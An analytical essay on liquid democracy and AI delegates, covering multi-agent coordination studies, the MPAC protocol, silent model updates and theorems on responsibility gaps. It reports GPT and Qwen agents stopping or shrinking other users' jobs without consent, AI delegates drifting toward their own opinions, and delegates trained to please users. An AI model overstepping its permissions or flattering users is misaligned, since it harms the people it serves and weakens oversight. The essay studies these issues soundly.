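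Neither experiment involved voting, where it may be proper for many delegates to agree. But they do show that the number of copies in a group is a poor measure of how many separate judgments it contains. Bots that vote for different owners would have different inputs, which might keep their judgments different. But in the experiment with fictional voters, models acting as trustees still drifted towards their own opinions on contested subjects.

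The routing experiment also points to a kind of power that no cap on votes can limit. Each agent controlled only its own trip, but whoever wrote the daily message could sway nearly all 50 with one sentence. The same could happen without any delegation. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, prefer AI-assisted deliberation to liquid democracy, with AI systems summarising thousands of contributions while people keep the decisions. Everyone would then keep their own vote, but if one model wrote the summaries everyone read, any slant in them would reach all the voters. Enríquez and colleagues acknowledge that such summaries often underrepresent minority views.

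### One shared agent or one for each person

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) found that a single agent acting for everyone often gets better results than separate agents for each user, even though it would seem to be a greater worry than one model behind everyone's delegate. The paper compared this kind of agent, called a coordinator, with teams of agents that each serve one user and can message each other. The 77 scenarios involve shared resources such as a computing budget, a clinic's calendar or a group food order.

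In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers share a budget that is too small for all their jobs. The score is the value of the finished work as a percentage of the best possible:

| | Coordinator | Team with messages | Team without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64 | 30 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32 | 12 | 2 |

Larger teams did worse, partly because many agents never acted. In teams of four running on Sonnet 5, 66% of the agents acted, compared with 10% in teams of 16. In another setting, one user had a particular request for a group's food order or trip booking. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did. The agent making the order or booking had nearly always been sent the request, but in a third to a half of cases it committed before the message reached its context.

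A run can score a high total without serving every user well. In the budget scenarios, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs without it. Whether this counts as success depends on whether the group wants to get the most valuable work done or to let each person control their own share.

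Paliskara and colleagues also found ways to improve the teams, most of which did not require giving one agent control. In the budget scenarios, they added a team lead told to rank jobs by value. Teams of four and eight with such a lead did better than the coordinator, even when the lead could only give advice. Opus 5 agents merging a set of software changes before a deadline needed no lead once they all knew the release manager's priorities. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for a coordinator without those instructions.

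Letting only one agent place the group orders made almost no difference. A check that stopped an agent from placing an order until it had read all its messages did help. In reruns of failed Opus 5 cases, the agents honoured the request in 73% of cases with this check, compared with 46% with no changes.

The cooperative could therefore give each member a separate agent without poor coordination, as long as the agents share a priority order and read each other's messages before they act. Somebody still has to set that order, as the researchers or a release manager did in the experiments. In a group of equals, the members would have to agree on it, and if they did so by delegated vote, the conflict between a cap and the right to delegate would apply to that vote too.

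## Predicting the effect of a changed instruction and withdrawing it

Delegates in liquid democracy have no fixed term, and nothing binds them to vote as their followers wish. Followers who dislike what a delegate does can move their votes elsewhere, as about 50 Pirate Party members did after Martin Haase passed their votes to an opponent of the basic income motion. Haase explained that as a linguist he had objected to the motion's wording too, but Der Spiegel, as quoted by Brubach and colleagues, reported that this did not convince his supporters.

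The withdrawals came after the vote, too late to help the motion. They reduced Haase's weight in later votes and may have contributed to his later support for a revised motion. But members who leave a delegate also need to find one who is more likely to vote as they wish. This is harder than it looks when a central rule decides where votes go, because the rule can make a delegate's record misleading.

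### Choosing a delegate by their record

Brubach and colleagues consider people who know how others' votes were used in the past but don't know the central rule or cannot run it. These people can only assume that a delegate's next vote will go much as the last one did.

The test for a rule involves two votes in sequence, with one person changing their instructions in between. Let $r_O(v)$ be the expected share of $v$'s vote that went to outcome $O$ in the first vote. Let $P_1$ be the delegates this person accepted at first and $P_2$ the delegates they accept now. The new delegates strictly favour $O$ if every one of them has a higher rating than every old one:

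$$\min_{v \in P_2} r_O(v) > \max_{u \in P_1} r_O(u).$$

A rule has *local predictability* if such a switch can never lower $O$'s expected share of the votes. If $s_1(O)$ and $s_2(O)$ are its shares in the two votes, then

$$\mathbb{E}[s_2(O)] \geq \mathbb{E}[s_1(O)].$$

The expectation is taken over any randomness in the rule. The requirement is weak, since Ada's switch may achieve nothing as long as it doesn't backfire. Brubach and colleagues ask whether it might be too weak to be useful. They then show that the flow-based rule, which minimizes the largest weight held by any casting voter, fails it.

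### A switch that backfires

Their example has seven people. To reproduce its vote totals, suppose the cooperative has Fay and a seventh member, Gil, and the following instructions:

- Dora votes yes, and Emil and Fay vote no.
- Ada delegates to Dora, and Gil delegates to Ada.
- Cem delegates to Emil.
- Bo accepts either Dora or Emil.

Bo's vote is the only one the rule could assign to more than one delegate. Without it, Dora has three votes, Emil has two and Fay has one. Assigning it to Dora would raise the largest weight to four, so the rule assigns it to Emil, and "no" wins by four to three.

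Ada later decides that no was the better choice. Her delegate Dora's vote went to yes and Bo's went to no, so she switches to Bo. Bo now holds three votes, because Gil's comes along with Ada's. Emil would have five votes if all three went to him, so the rule sends them to Dora, and yes wins four to three.

| | Dora (yes) | Emil (no) | Fay (no) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First vote, Bo to Emil (chosen) | 3 | 3 | 1 | no, 4–3 |
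| First vote, Bo to Dora | 4 | 2 | 1 | yes, 4–3 |
| Second vote, Bo to Emil | 1 | 5 | 1 | no, 6–1 |
| Second vote, Bo to Dora (chosen) | 4 | 2 | 1 | yes, 4–3 |

Bo's instructions were the same both times. His record showed how the rule had balanced the weights, which was a poor guide to where his votes would go once he held three. Ada would have done better to name Emil directly. Emil would then have cast four votes, Bo's vote would have gone to Dora, and "no" would have won by five to two.

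If the rule could split Bo's three votes, it would send two to Dora and one to Emil, so each would cast three. No would still win by four to three. Ada's switch would be useless, but it wouldn't help the other side.

Brubach and colleagues say that some natural rules with a power cap would also lack local predictability, but they give no example. The same seven people can serve as one. Suppose the cap is four votes and the rule sends Bo's votes to Emil unless that would break the cap. Ada's switch would bring Emil to five, so the rule would send all three of Bo's votes to Dora instead.

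Breadth-first delegation, which uses the shortest path to a casting voter, avoids the problem because the number of votes Bo holds has no effect on his path. Brubach and colleagues sketch a proof, which runs as follows when filled in:

1. All the votes a person holds go to the same casting voter, so every rating is either 0% or 100%. If Ada's new delegates strictly favour no, all their votes went to no last time, while her own went to yes.
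2. Her new delegates' paths therefore did not run through her, and they are still there after she switches. Her vote joins one of them and goes to no.
3. Anyone else whose vote went to no also still has their old path. They would leave it only for a better path through Ada, and that path now ends in no as well.

The No side keeps every vote it had and gains at least Ada's. LiquidFeedback is also locally predictable, but the published description of Google Votes is too incomplete to tell whether it is.

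The counterexample depends on the rule's objective, so it would also apply to an AI aggregator that kept everyone's load even, as software often does with work. Suppose the cooperative's assistant passes customer complaints to Dora, who is quick, or Emil, who is careful. Ada sends her complaints through Bo because his have been going to Emil. If the assistant keeps each person's complaints together, adding Ada's to Bo's could make it send the whole batch to Dora to even the load. The flow-based rule requires votes to stay together, but complaints can be split, so the assistant could avoid this by sending Dora only the overflow.

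An assistant that routes instructions by its own judgement gives members no guarantee that they can predict the effect of changing or withdrawing an instruction, though they could test the assistant by changing one instruction at a time.

### Delegations that change over time

Local predictability compares the situations before and after Ada makes a change, with everyone else's choices held fixed. Grossi and Nitsche object to treating delegations as static. A LiquidFeedback member can choose a default delegate, another for a policy area and another for a single issue, and the software uses the most specific choice. Members see how their delegates vote and adjust their delegations. On this view, one surprising result does less damage if members notice it and respond before the next vote.

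Their model also changes how one measures a delegate's power. Voting directly suspends a delegation, so a delegate rarely casts all the votes that could reach them. Suppose everyone votes directly with probability $p$, independently of the others, and let $d_i$ be the number of steps from person $i$ to delegate $t$. If $t$ votes, the expected number of votes they cast is

$$\mathbb{E}[V_t] = 1 + \sum_{i \in S} (1-p)^{d_i},$$

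where $S$ is the set of people whose votes could reach $t$. If $p$ is one half, a delegate at the end of a single chain of 10,000 people can expect to cast about two votes. A delegate with 10,000 direct followers can expect to cast 5,001. Grossi and Nitsche conclude that long chains are less dangerous than they look, because everybody along the way can interrupt them. They add that limits on passing votes along could make matters worse, by encouraging people to delegate straight to whoever seems powerful.

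Assuming that people step in half the time is generous, though. If they step in only 1% of the time, the long chain delivers about 100 votes and the direct followers deliver 9,901. People who delegate to an AI to avoid reading bills will probably step in rarely, and they have little reason to go through a chain, so the model is little reassurance in that case. Adjusting over time also requires a series of decisions, so it doesn't help Ada if the cooperative votes only once on whether to delete its old database.

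### Objections to instant recall

The power to withdraw a vote at any moment may be too strong. *Political Representation in Liquid Democracy* (Valsangiacomo, 2021) discusses a "harshness objection", which it attributes to *Can the Recall Improve Electoral Representation?* (Vandamme, 2020). If delegates face a kind of public trial over each decision, few people will want the role, and those who take it may stop using their own judgement. Haase later supported the revised motion, perhaps because the revision fixed the wording he disliked, or perhaps because he wanted his followers back.

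Valsangiacomo replies that voters should focus on choosing delegates who already share their aims, an approach she takes from the political scientist Jane Mansbridge. Recall then becomes a last resort for serious misconduct or for delegates who refuse to explain themselves. She compares it to an employer's power of dismissal, which doesn't change how an honest employee works. She concedes that if followers constantly monitor and punish delegates, delegates will start voting to keep their followers. The Pirate Party members left Haase promptly over one vote on basic income, which was a major issue, even though he had offered them a reason.

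Long delegation chains take a lot of effort to monitor, which Valsangiacomo sees as another reason for voters to choose carefully at the start. Voorbergen (2024), in *Liquid Representation*, is more pessimistic. The Dutch parliament voted on 4,545 motions in 2019, almost ninety a week, and few citizens could follow that many. Good representatives will also sometimes disagree with the people they represent, so an unexpected vote doesn't by itself show that a delegate has served anyone badly. Followers therefore need an explanation, but in most systems people can become delegates merely because others picked them, without agreeing to explain anything. Voorbergen suggests requiring people to consent before they can receive votes.

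Even a willing delegate can lose track of why people chose them. In one of Voorbergen's examples, two voters choose the same delegate, one for her views on abortion and the other for her medical experience. She passes both votes to an activist who shares her views but has no medical background. The voter who wanted medical experience can recall his vote and choose someone else, but that person may also pass it on for a reason unrelated to medical experience. Voorbergen concludes that recall cannot make national decisions legitimate when voters cannot judge their representatives' performance. The objection is much weaker in a cooperative of five, where Ada can ask Bo for his reasons.

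Using an AI delegate removes the worry that recall will put off candidates. But the company that supplies the delegate may want to keep its users and could train the delegate to please them, so the pressure on independent judgement remains. Ada could have another AI system monitor the delegate's votes, but then she would need a way to check the monitor.

### When an agent's record goes out of date

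A human delegate's views usually change slowly, but a company can replace the model behind an AI delegate overnight. Kang, Hsu and colleagues tested the effect of such a replacement in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026). They describe an agent as $A = (M, \Sigma, P)$, where $M$ is the model, $\Sigma$ is the persona and memory its owner has given it, and $P$ covers the task and the format of its prompts. They swapped $M$ among three open-weight models and kept everything else the same.

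The persona described an assistant that treats rules as non-negotiable, and the memory recorded three times it had resisted pressure to cut corners. In each run, the researchers first asked the agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, then gave it a workplace scenario with a correct answer, and finally challenged its decision. They counted a difference between models as drift only if it was larger than the difference between two runs of the same model.

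Over 5,760 runs, some swaps changed how often the agent complied and others did not. All the models promised to comply, so their promises did not show which swaps mattered. The persona and memory greatly improved compliance in one model and made almost no difference in the other two. So if Ada loads her old instructions into a new model, she does not get the same delegate, and she learns very little by asking the new one whether it will follow them.

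She may not even know that the model has changed, because providers update models without renaming them (Kaplan, 2026, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*). Kaplan cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

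A model's behavior may change even when its dated version name does not. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026), the same dated version of GPT-4o evaluated agents that adapt to feedback. The effect under study averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper calls a silent update the only plausible explanation. A fault in the rerun could also produce eight exact zeros, although the researchers checked that the procedure and the version were identical. In a small manual test in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. That could be due to a silent change or the model's ordinary variation.

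A model's settings can also affect its behaviour. Kaplan trained a small Qwen model on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its behaviour looked normal until 90% of the advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, it got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. A company that turned off reasoning to save money could therefore expose a change that earlier tests had missed. Small changes of wording can also have large effects. In Ezaki and colleagues' simulation, one added sentence kept nearly all the commuters on the crowded road.

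The cooperative can check for such changes by keeping a set of past requests and running them again after every update. *RADE* (2026) gives a simple measure for this. The drift between two versions of a system is the share of requests whose outcome changes. If $X$ is the set of saved requests, and $\text{old}(x)$ and $\text{new}(x)$ are the outcomes that the two versions choose for request $x$, then

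$$\text{drift} = \frac{\text{number of } x \text{ in } X \text{ with } \text{new}(x) \neq \text{old}(x)}{\text{number of requests in } X}.$$

If the assistant treats 14 of 200 saved requests differently, the drift is 7%. The new decisions may be better, but somebody should read those 14 cases. If the outcome is defined only as whether the assistant delegated a vote, the drift won't include a switch of delegate from Bo to Emil.

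Some of the 14 may be noise. Kaplan cites tests by Chen, Zaharia and Zou in which the same version of a model gave different answers on repeated runs 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another. The cooperative should therefore run the old version twice and compare the results. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) uses a similar design to test wording, running each prompt 20 or 30 times, sometimes unchanged and sometimes with synonyms swapped in.

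Local predictability offers no protection here, because it assumes that everyone except Ada gives the same instructions in both votes. Breadth-first delegation can guarantee that her vote follows Bo's, but not that an AI delegate with a long record of voting no will vote no again after an update. To address this, delegations to an AI system could lapse whenever its model, prompt or tools change, until each follower renews them. This would work only if the provider announced the change. Valsangiacomo also suggests regular invitations to renew delegations, but to stop citizens from delegating once and forgetting about politics.

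### Withdrawing authority from an AI agent

Ada can take her vote back from Bo at any time before the count. An AI agent with standing permission to publish releases may act at any moment, so she has no fixed deadline for withdrawing her support. If she withdraws it on Saturday, she is too late to stop the Friday release. The cooperative can publish a corrected version, but it may not be able to recover the customer data that the faulty one overwrote.

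*MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) proposes a protocol that gives principals some chance to step in earlier. It is meant for agents with independent principals, such as two engineers' coding agents editing the same files. Qian and colleagues point out that the two main protocols, MCP for using tools and A2A for handing tasks to other agents, both assume that one principal is in charge.

In an MPAC session, a program called the coordinator grants each agent a role according to an agreed policy, so an agent cannot become an arbiter just by asking. In sessions with the stricter governance rules, agents must announce an intent before they change anything. The intent states what the agent plans to do, which resources the plan involves and when the intent expires. If the agent withdraws the intent, the coordinator automatically rejects any pending operation that depends on it.

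This restores much of what a voter has before the count. Suppose the assistant has announced its intent to make Friday's release and is waiting for approval when Ada changes her mind. It can withdraw the intent, and the release will not go ahead. But agents withdraw their own intents, so Ada depends on the assistant to act on her message. If it doesn't, somebody with the authority to settle conflicts has to intervene.

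How much time she has depends on which of two modes the session uses. In *pre-commit* mode, an agent proposes a change and waits for the coordinator's authorisation before carrying it out. In *post-commit* mode, it acts first and reports afterwards, and the others may then have to compensate for what it did. Qian and colleagues recommend pre-commit for work between organisations. For irreversible actions, only pre-commit leaves time for a recall, and even then the recall can come too late. The coordinator can reject an operation until the agent reports it done, so a rejection may arrive after the agent has acted.

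An instruction with an expiry date lapses by itself, unlike LiquidFeedback's default delegations, which last until somebody changes them. This is safer for a principal who forgets about an old instruction, though instructions for long tasks then need renewing. MPAC also forbids agents to change shared resources while the coordinator is unreachable. Without this rule, an agent could keep acting on a withdrawn instruction because the withdrawal had not yet reached it.

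If nobody settles a conflict in time, the coordinator freezes the disputed resource and blocks new changes to it. The freeze prevents an irreversible mistake, but on a Friday release it gives Emil what he wants. Another provision resembles vote delegation in that a different agent can take over the intent of an agent that drops out, if the session's governance rules allow it. A task that Ada gave her own agent could end up with Emil's agent, and she would need to know this before she could withdraw the task.

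Qian and colleagues ran seven live demonstrations, most of them with Claude agents, and one included a withdrawn intent and the rejection that followed. They also wrote 66 tests of ways to get around the rules, such as claiming an arbiter's role. The demonstrations and tests are good evidence that the software enforces the protocol, but they don't show whether a person would notice a bad plan in time to stop it.

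MPAC leaves issuing identities and managing keys to other systems, so if the assistant has given a sub-agent a password for the publishing service, withdrawing the intent does not cancel the password. Reid and colleagues also found that agents' credentials are hard to withdraw. A central delegation rule avoids this problem because it recalculates every path from people's current wishes. When Ada stops delegating to Bo, her vote no longer reaches Dora or anyone else further along. A chain of AI agents would behave like this only if every service checked, just before each action, that Ada's permission still stood.

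Withdrawing an agent's authority also cannot undo what it has learned. Bo can cast Ada's vote without access to her affairs, but an agent that works for her may have read her messages and stored copies elsewhere. After withdrawing its authority, Ada should change any passwords it has seen.

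## Assigning responsibility for the outcome

Suppose the release goes ahead by Dora's three votes to Emil's two and corrupts some customers' data. The records are complete. Ada can see that her vote went through Bo to Dora, and the assistant's log shows which sub-agent tested the release and which one published it. The customers want to know who will answer for the damage, but the records don't settle that. Dora cast the deciding votes, but two of them came from Ada and Bo. The assistant left Emil's condition about the bug out of its instructions to the testing sub-agent, and all five members had allowed it to publish releases without a final check.

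Assigning responsibility is difficult partly because "responsible" has several meanings. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book on AI, gives the example of a scientist who drops a tube of poison because a fly gets in her eye. She is causally responsible for the deaths that follow. If she drops it on purpose, she is also morally responsible, which means that others may rightly blame or punish her. She also has role responsibilities, such as checking her tubes for cracks, whether or not anything goes wrong. A log can show that the testing sub-agent helped to cause the damage, but establishing blame also requires facts about what people knew and what the cooperative had asked them to do.

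### Who could have prevented the result

One way to make blame precise is to ask who could have prevented the outcome. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, call someone responsible if, at some point in the process, they could have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. The definition builds on a principle that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt formulated, and rejected, in 1969: people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise.

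Several people can be responsible at once under this definition. If the US President vetoes a bill and Congress does not override the veto, both are responsible for the bill's failure, because the President could have signed it and Congress could have overridden the veto. Naumov and Tao call this *diffusion of responsibility*. They prove that if people decide in turn and can see all earlier moves, the only procedures free of diffusion are *elected dictatorships*. In an elected dictatorship, every course of events reaches a point at which one person alone can secure any of the possible results.

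It is also possible that nobody is responsible. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025), a dean passes an unpopular decision to a committee of three, which votes by secret ballot. No member can guarantee either result, so none is responsible. The dean is, because she could have decided the matter herself. The paper proves that, when everyone knows what has happened so far, a procedure for yes-or-no decisions always leaves someone responsible if and only if it is an elected dictatorship, in which there is always some point where one person can secure either result. That person is responsible because they could have prevented the result that occurred.

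Vote delegation can create such a dictator. Once the cooperative's delegations are final, Dora's three votes let her secure either result, so she alone is responsible for the release in this sense. If all five members had voted directly by secret ballot and yes had won by three to two, nobody would have been responsible in this sense. A cap of two votes per person would also leave nobody able to decide alone, so limiting one person's power can make it harder to hold one person to account.

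This test of responsibility is demanding, though. In the three-to-two vote, each yes voter could have stopped the release by voting no, given how the others voted, and most people would give all three some of the blame.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think there may be nobody to blame when an AI system makes a mistake. Andreas Matthias introduced this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). People usually hold a machine's designers or operators responsible for its errors because they control what it does. Matthias argued that this fails for machines that learn from experience, because nobody can fully predict or control them. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that they will do things for which nobody is responsible.

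*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* describes a well-known example by Robert Sparrow, in which an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The aircraft makes the decision itself, for reasons it has formed from experience. A human pilot who did this would be a war criminal, but punishing an aircraft makes little sense, and its commanders neither ordered the attack nor foresaw it.

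The chapter on autonomous technologies distinguishes a responsibility gap, where even perfect knowledge of the facts would not reveal anyone to blame, from the *problem of many hands*, where many people are to blame and it is hard to work out how much each contributed. The 1987 capsizing of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise off Zeebrugge, in which nearly 200 people died, was a problem of many hands. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, somebody else had failed to check them, and the ship was unstable to begin with.

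Critics have attacked almost every step of Matthias's argument. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) surveys their replies. Sven Nyholm argues that people can be responsible for machines they supervise without controlling each action, just as they can for other people they supervise. Daniel Tigard thinks the idea of a gap is confused, because there is no gap if some human is responsible, and the demand to blame someone is mistaken if there is no suitable target. Christian List suggests treating some AI systems like companies, which can bear some responsibility as groups. The Cambridge chapter objects that blame is pointless unless it can affect its target, and that it cannot affect current AI systems in this way.

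Danaher thinks a responsibility gap is sometimes welcome. A doctor with two dying patients and time to save only one will feel some guilt whichever she chooses. Leaving the choice to a machine could spare her that burden, but only if people accept that nobody bears full responsibility for the choice. He defends this only for tragic choices, where every option wrongs somebody, and only for some of those.

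A preventable bug is not a tragic choice, and Nyholm's reply seems to fit the cooperative well. Its members could not predict everything the assistant would do, but they knew it might make mistakes and could have required a person to approve each release. Likewise, someone who keeps a dangerous dog can be responsible for a bite they did not foresee. The cooperative therefore looks more like the ferry than like Sparrow's aircraft.

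How much a responsibility gap matters also depends on which kind of responsibility is missing. A European Commission report that Danaher discusses distinguishes several gaps, including a *culpability gap*, where there is nobody to blame, and a *compensation gap*, where there is nobody to pay compensation. The cooperative can compensate its customers without first deciding whether Dora deserves blame.

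### A theorem about people and AI agents in a loop

*The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) argues mathematically that responsibility gaps are unavoidable in some groups of people and AI agents. It models a group as a graph in which an arrow from one member to another means that the first member's output influences the second. The theorem concerns *mixed feedback cycles*, which are loops of influence that contain at least one person and one AI agent. For example, the cooperative's assistant may instruct the testing sub-agent, the sub-agent may report to Dora, and Dora's comments may then change the assistant's next instructions.

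The model gives each AI agent $m$ two scores between 0 and 1. *Executive autonomy*, $\alpha^X(m)$, is the share of its behaviour that comes from its own policy instead of one aligned with its human supervisor. *Epistemic autonomy*, $\alpha^E(m)$, measures how independent its beliefs $B_m$ are of the supervisor's beliefs $B_h$:

$$\alpha^E(m) = 1 - \frac{I(B_m; B_h)}{H(B_m)}.$$

Here $H(B_m)$ is the uncertainty about what the agent believes, and $I(B_m;B_h)$ is how much of that uncertainty goes away when we know what the supervisor believes. The agent's *compound autonomy* is the product of the two scores. The theorem uses $\hat\Lambda$, the smallest compound autonomy among the AI agents in mixed cycles.

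Let $\rho_i$ be the share of responsibility for an outcome that falls on member $i$. Let $\kappa_i$ be the probability of that outcome given what $i$ knew and chose to do. Tibebu and Shemtaga set four conditions, or axioms, for a legitimate way of assigning responsibility:

- **Attributability.** If $\rho_i > 0$, then $i$'s action must have changed the probability of the outcome.
- **Foreseeability bound.** Nobody's share may exceed the probability with which they could foresee the outcome, so $\rho_i \le \kappa_i$.
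- **Non-vacuity.** At least one member's share must reach some fixed minimum above zero.
- **Completeness.** The shares must add up to 1.

The theorem says that no assignment meets all four conditions if $\hat\Lambda$ is greater than $1 - 1/|C|$, where $|C|$ is the number of members in the smallest mixed cycle. The proof runs as follows:

1. Take an outcome that only the members of this cycle can affect. By attributability, everyone else's share is zero.
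2. According to a lemma, no member of the cycle can foresee this outcome with a probability above $1 - \hat\Lambda$. Each would have to predict what the AI agents in the loop will do, and those agents act partly on beliefs that nobody else can see.
3. By the foreseeability bound, each member's share is at most $1 - \hat\Lambda$, so all the shares together come to at most $|C|(1 - \hat\Lambda)$.
4. Completeness requires a total of 1. This is impossible if $|C|(1-\hat\Lambda) < 1$, which is the same as $\hat\Lambda > 1 - 1/|C|$.

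Suppose the assistant and the testing sub-agent each score 0.9 for both kinds of autonomy, so that each has a compound autonomy of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Their loop with Dora has three members, which puts the threshold at 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. Each member can bear at most 0.19 of the responsibility, so together they can bear

$$3 \times (1 - 0.81) = 0.57.$$

The other 0.43 falls on nobody.

Tibebu and Shemtaga work through similar cases with invented figures. All of those in the table have a smallest loop of three:

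| System | Compound autonomy | Most responsibility the loop can bear |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital decision support | 0.175 | 2.475 |
| Financial trading | 0.621 | 1.137 |
| Trading with more autonomous agents | 0.700 | 0.900 |
| The cooperative's release | 0.810 | 0.570 |

Only the last two fall below the required total of 1. In another of their examples, officials review an AI system's drafts but send nothing back until the next decision. This system has no loop, so the theorem does not apply, however autonomous the AI is. They therefore suggest preventing AI agents from adapting to their reviewers' responses within the same decision. That would be strange advice for the cooperative, because the assistant would have to ignore Dora's comments until after the release, and those comments are the cooperative's best chance of catching a mistake beforehand.

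### Problems with the proof

The arithmetic in the last two steps is correct, but the axioms already conflict in cases without any AI. Suppose Bo publishes a release alone, knowing there is a 1% chance it will corrupt customers' data, and it does. Nobody else affected the outcome, so attributability rules out everyone but Bo. The foreseeability bound limits his share to 0.01, because that is the probability he gave the damage. Completeness requires the shares to total 1, so the remaining 0.99 must be assigned, but there is nobody it can be assigned to.

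Most people would hold Bo fully responsible, because he knew the risk and took it. Tibebu and Shemtaga intend the bound to be absolute and defend it with the principle that "ought implies can". But Bo could have waited, and he knew of a reason to wait. Tibebu and Shemtaga also cite the idea in tort law (the law of compensation for harm) that liability should grow with the probability that the defendant's act caused the harm. That probability concerns a harm that has already occurred, and for Bo it is 100%. An axiom based on it would let him bear full responsibility, but the theorem would then need a different proof.

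Bo's case also contradicts their claim that an acceptable assignment always exists below the threshold or without a mixed loop. In arguing for this claim, they assume that the members' probabilities of foreseeing the outcome add up to at least 1, but in Bo's case the sum is 0.01.

The lemma in step 2 has a separate problem: it starts with a limit on how much information a member has about the outcome but ends with a limit on the probability the member can assign to that outcome, which is a different quantity. Suppose an AI agent with a compound autonomy of 1 chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin that nobody else can see. By the lemma's reasoning, other members can predict its action with a probability of at most 0. But anyone who always guesses the same action will be right half the time, without any information about the toss.

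The paper's appendix contains a bound that allows for this:

$$\kappa_i \le P(o) + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,CI_i}.$$

Here $P(o)$ is the base rate, meaning how often the outcome occurs in general, and $CI_i$ is member $i$'s information about it. If the member has no information, the limit is the base rate. The lemma omits the base rate without explanation.

This changes the result for the cooperative. Suppose 40% of rushed releases corrupt data, and Dora and both AI agents have access to this figure. Each can then foresee the damage with a probability of about 0.4, however little they know about one another. The limits on their responsibility add up to 1.2, so each can bear a third of it. If only 1% of releases corrupt data, the three can bear only about 3% between them. Under these axioms, how much responsibility they can bear depends largely on how common the harm is, which has little to do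 with how autonomous the AI agents are.

Step 1 needs an outcome that nobody outside the loop can affect, which is also hard to guarantee. An outsider's action can change the inputs to the rules that the loop's members follow, even if, as Tibebu and Shemtaga argue, it doesn't change the rules themselves. Emil, for example, is outside the loop, but his instruction to the assistant may affect everything that follows.

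Tibebu and Shemtaga also simulated 3,000 random groups and found unassigned responsibility in every group above the threshold and in none below it. This result was guaranteed, because the program computed the unassigned share as $1 - |C|(1-\hat\Lambda)$, or zero if that was negative, which is positive exactly when $\hat\Lambda$ exceeds the threshold of $1 - 1/|C|$. They say that the simulations test only whether the model is internally consistent, and that autonomy still has to be measured in real systems.

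### Replies and alternatives in the paper

In their discussion section, Tibebu and Shemtaga consider weakening the axioms. If the shares need to add up only to some fraction $\gamma$, the threshold rises to $1 - \gamma/|C|$. With $\gamma$ = 0.5 and three members, the threshold is about 0.83, so the cooperative's case at 0.81 would pass. Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that the choice of $\gamma$ is a moral one, but regard any unassigned responsibility as a failure of governance. Weakening completeness does little for Bo, whose case fails for any $\gamma$ above 0.01.

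Another option is to limit the group's total responsibility to what its members could foresee if they pooled their knowledge. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that the conflict would then return at a higher level of autonomy. It would disappear if a member could share responsibility whenever the group had caused the outcome. They connect this view with Ubuntu and Confucian ethics, which treat responsibility as shared. They also mention assigning responsibility to coalitions instead of individuals, but leave the details to a later paper.

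In response to the expected calls for more transparency and auditing, the paper argues that an audit cannot help if nobody could have foreseen the outcome. It also argues that transparency helps only by making the AI agents' beliefs more predictable, which lowers the agents' epistemic autonomy. This is a fair point about the paper's model, but an audit can also reveal that a harm is common, and people can foresee a harm better once they know its base rate.

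None of these replies deals with the missing base rate or with Bo's 1% risk. The theorem's conclusion might still be true under better axioms, but the published proof does not establish it.

### How this differs from a voting theorem

A delegation cycle loses votes because nobody casts them. In a loop of influence, everyone acts and the release goes out, but responsibility for it is allegedly lost. A backup delegate can recover the votes in a delegation cycle, but adding another influence to a feedback loop doesn't make anyone answerable for the result.

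The closest parallel among the voting theorems is the conflict between a power cap and the right to delegate. When too few voters cast their own votes, some delegated votes cannot be assigned to anyone without exceeding the cap. Tibebu and Shemtaga make the same counting argument about responsibility. Completeness requires the members to bear all of it, and the foreseeability bound limits how much each may bear.

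The cooperative writes a numerical cap on votes into its rules, and anyone can count the votes. The cap on responsibility, however, comes from a lemma with a gap in its proof, and it uses scores that nobody has yet measured in a deployed system. So the voting theorem is secure, but the theorem on responsibility is much less so.

### Liability without perfect foresight

Courts have long dealt with harms that no single person foresaw or caused alone. Under *vicarious liability*, an employer must pay for harm that employees wrongfully cause in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong and could not have predicted the mistake. This drops the theorem's foreseeability bound. The same idea could make whoever deploys an AI agent pay for harm the agent causes, even if a court is unwilling to treat the agent as an employee.

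*Joint and several liability* applies when several parties cause a harm that nobody can divide between them. Suppose a court holds the cooperative and an outside supplier of the testing sub-agent jointly and severally liable for €10,000. The customers may claim the full amount from either, but not twice, and whoever pays can try to recover part of it from the other. If the supplier is bankrupt, the cooperative bears the whole loss. Tibebu and Shemtaga mention this doctrine as a model for distributed accountability and use it to support their completeness axiom. It fits that axiom badly, because each party is liable for 100% and the shares add up to 200%.

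Moral responsibility can work in a similar way. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) gives an example from Joseph Halpern in which two factories each decide whether to pollute a river, and the fish die only if both do. Each factory could have saved the fish by not polluting, so each is responsible for all the deaths, even though the other also polluted.

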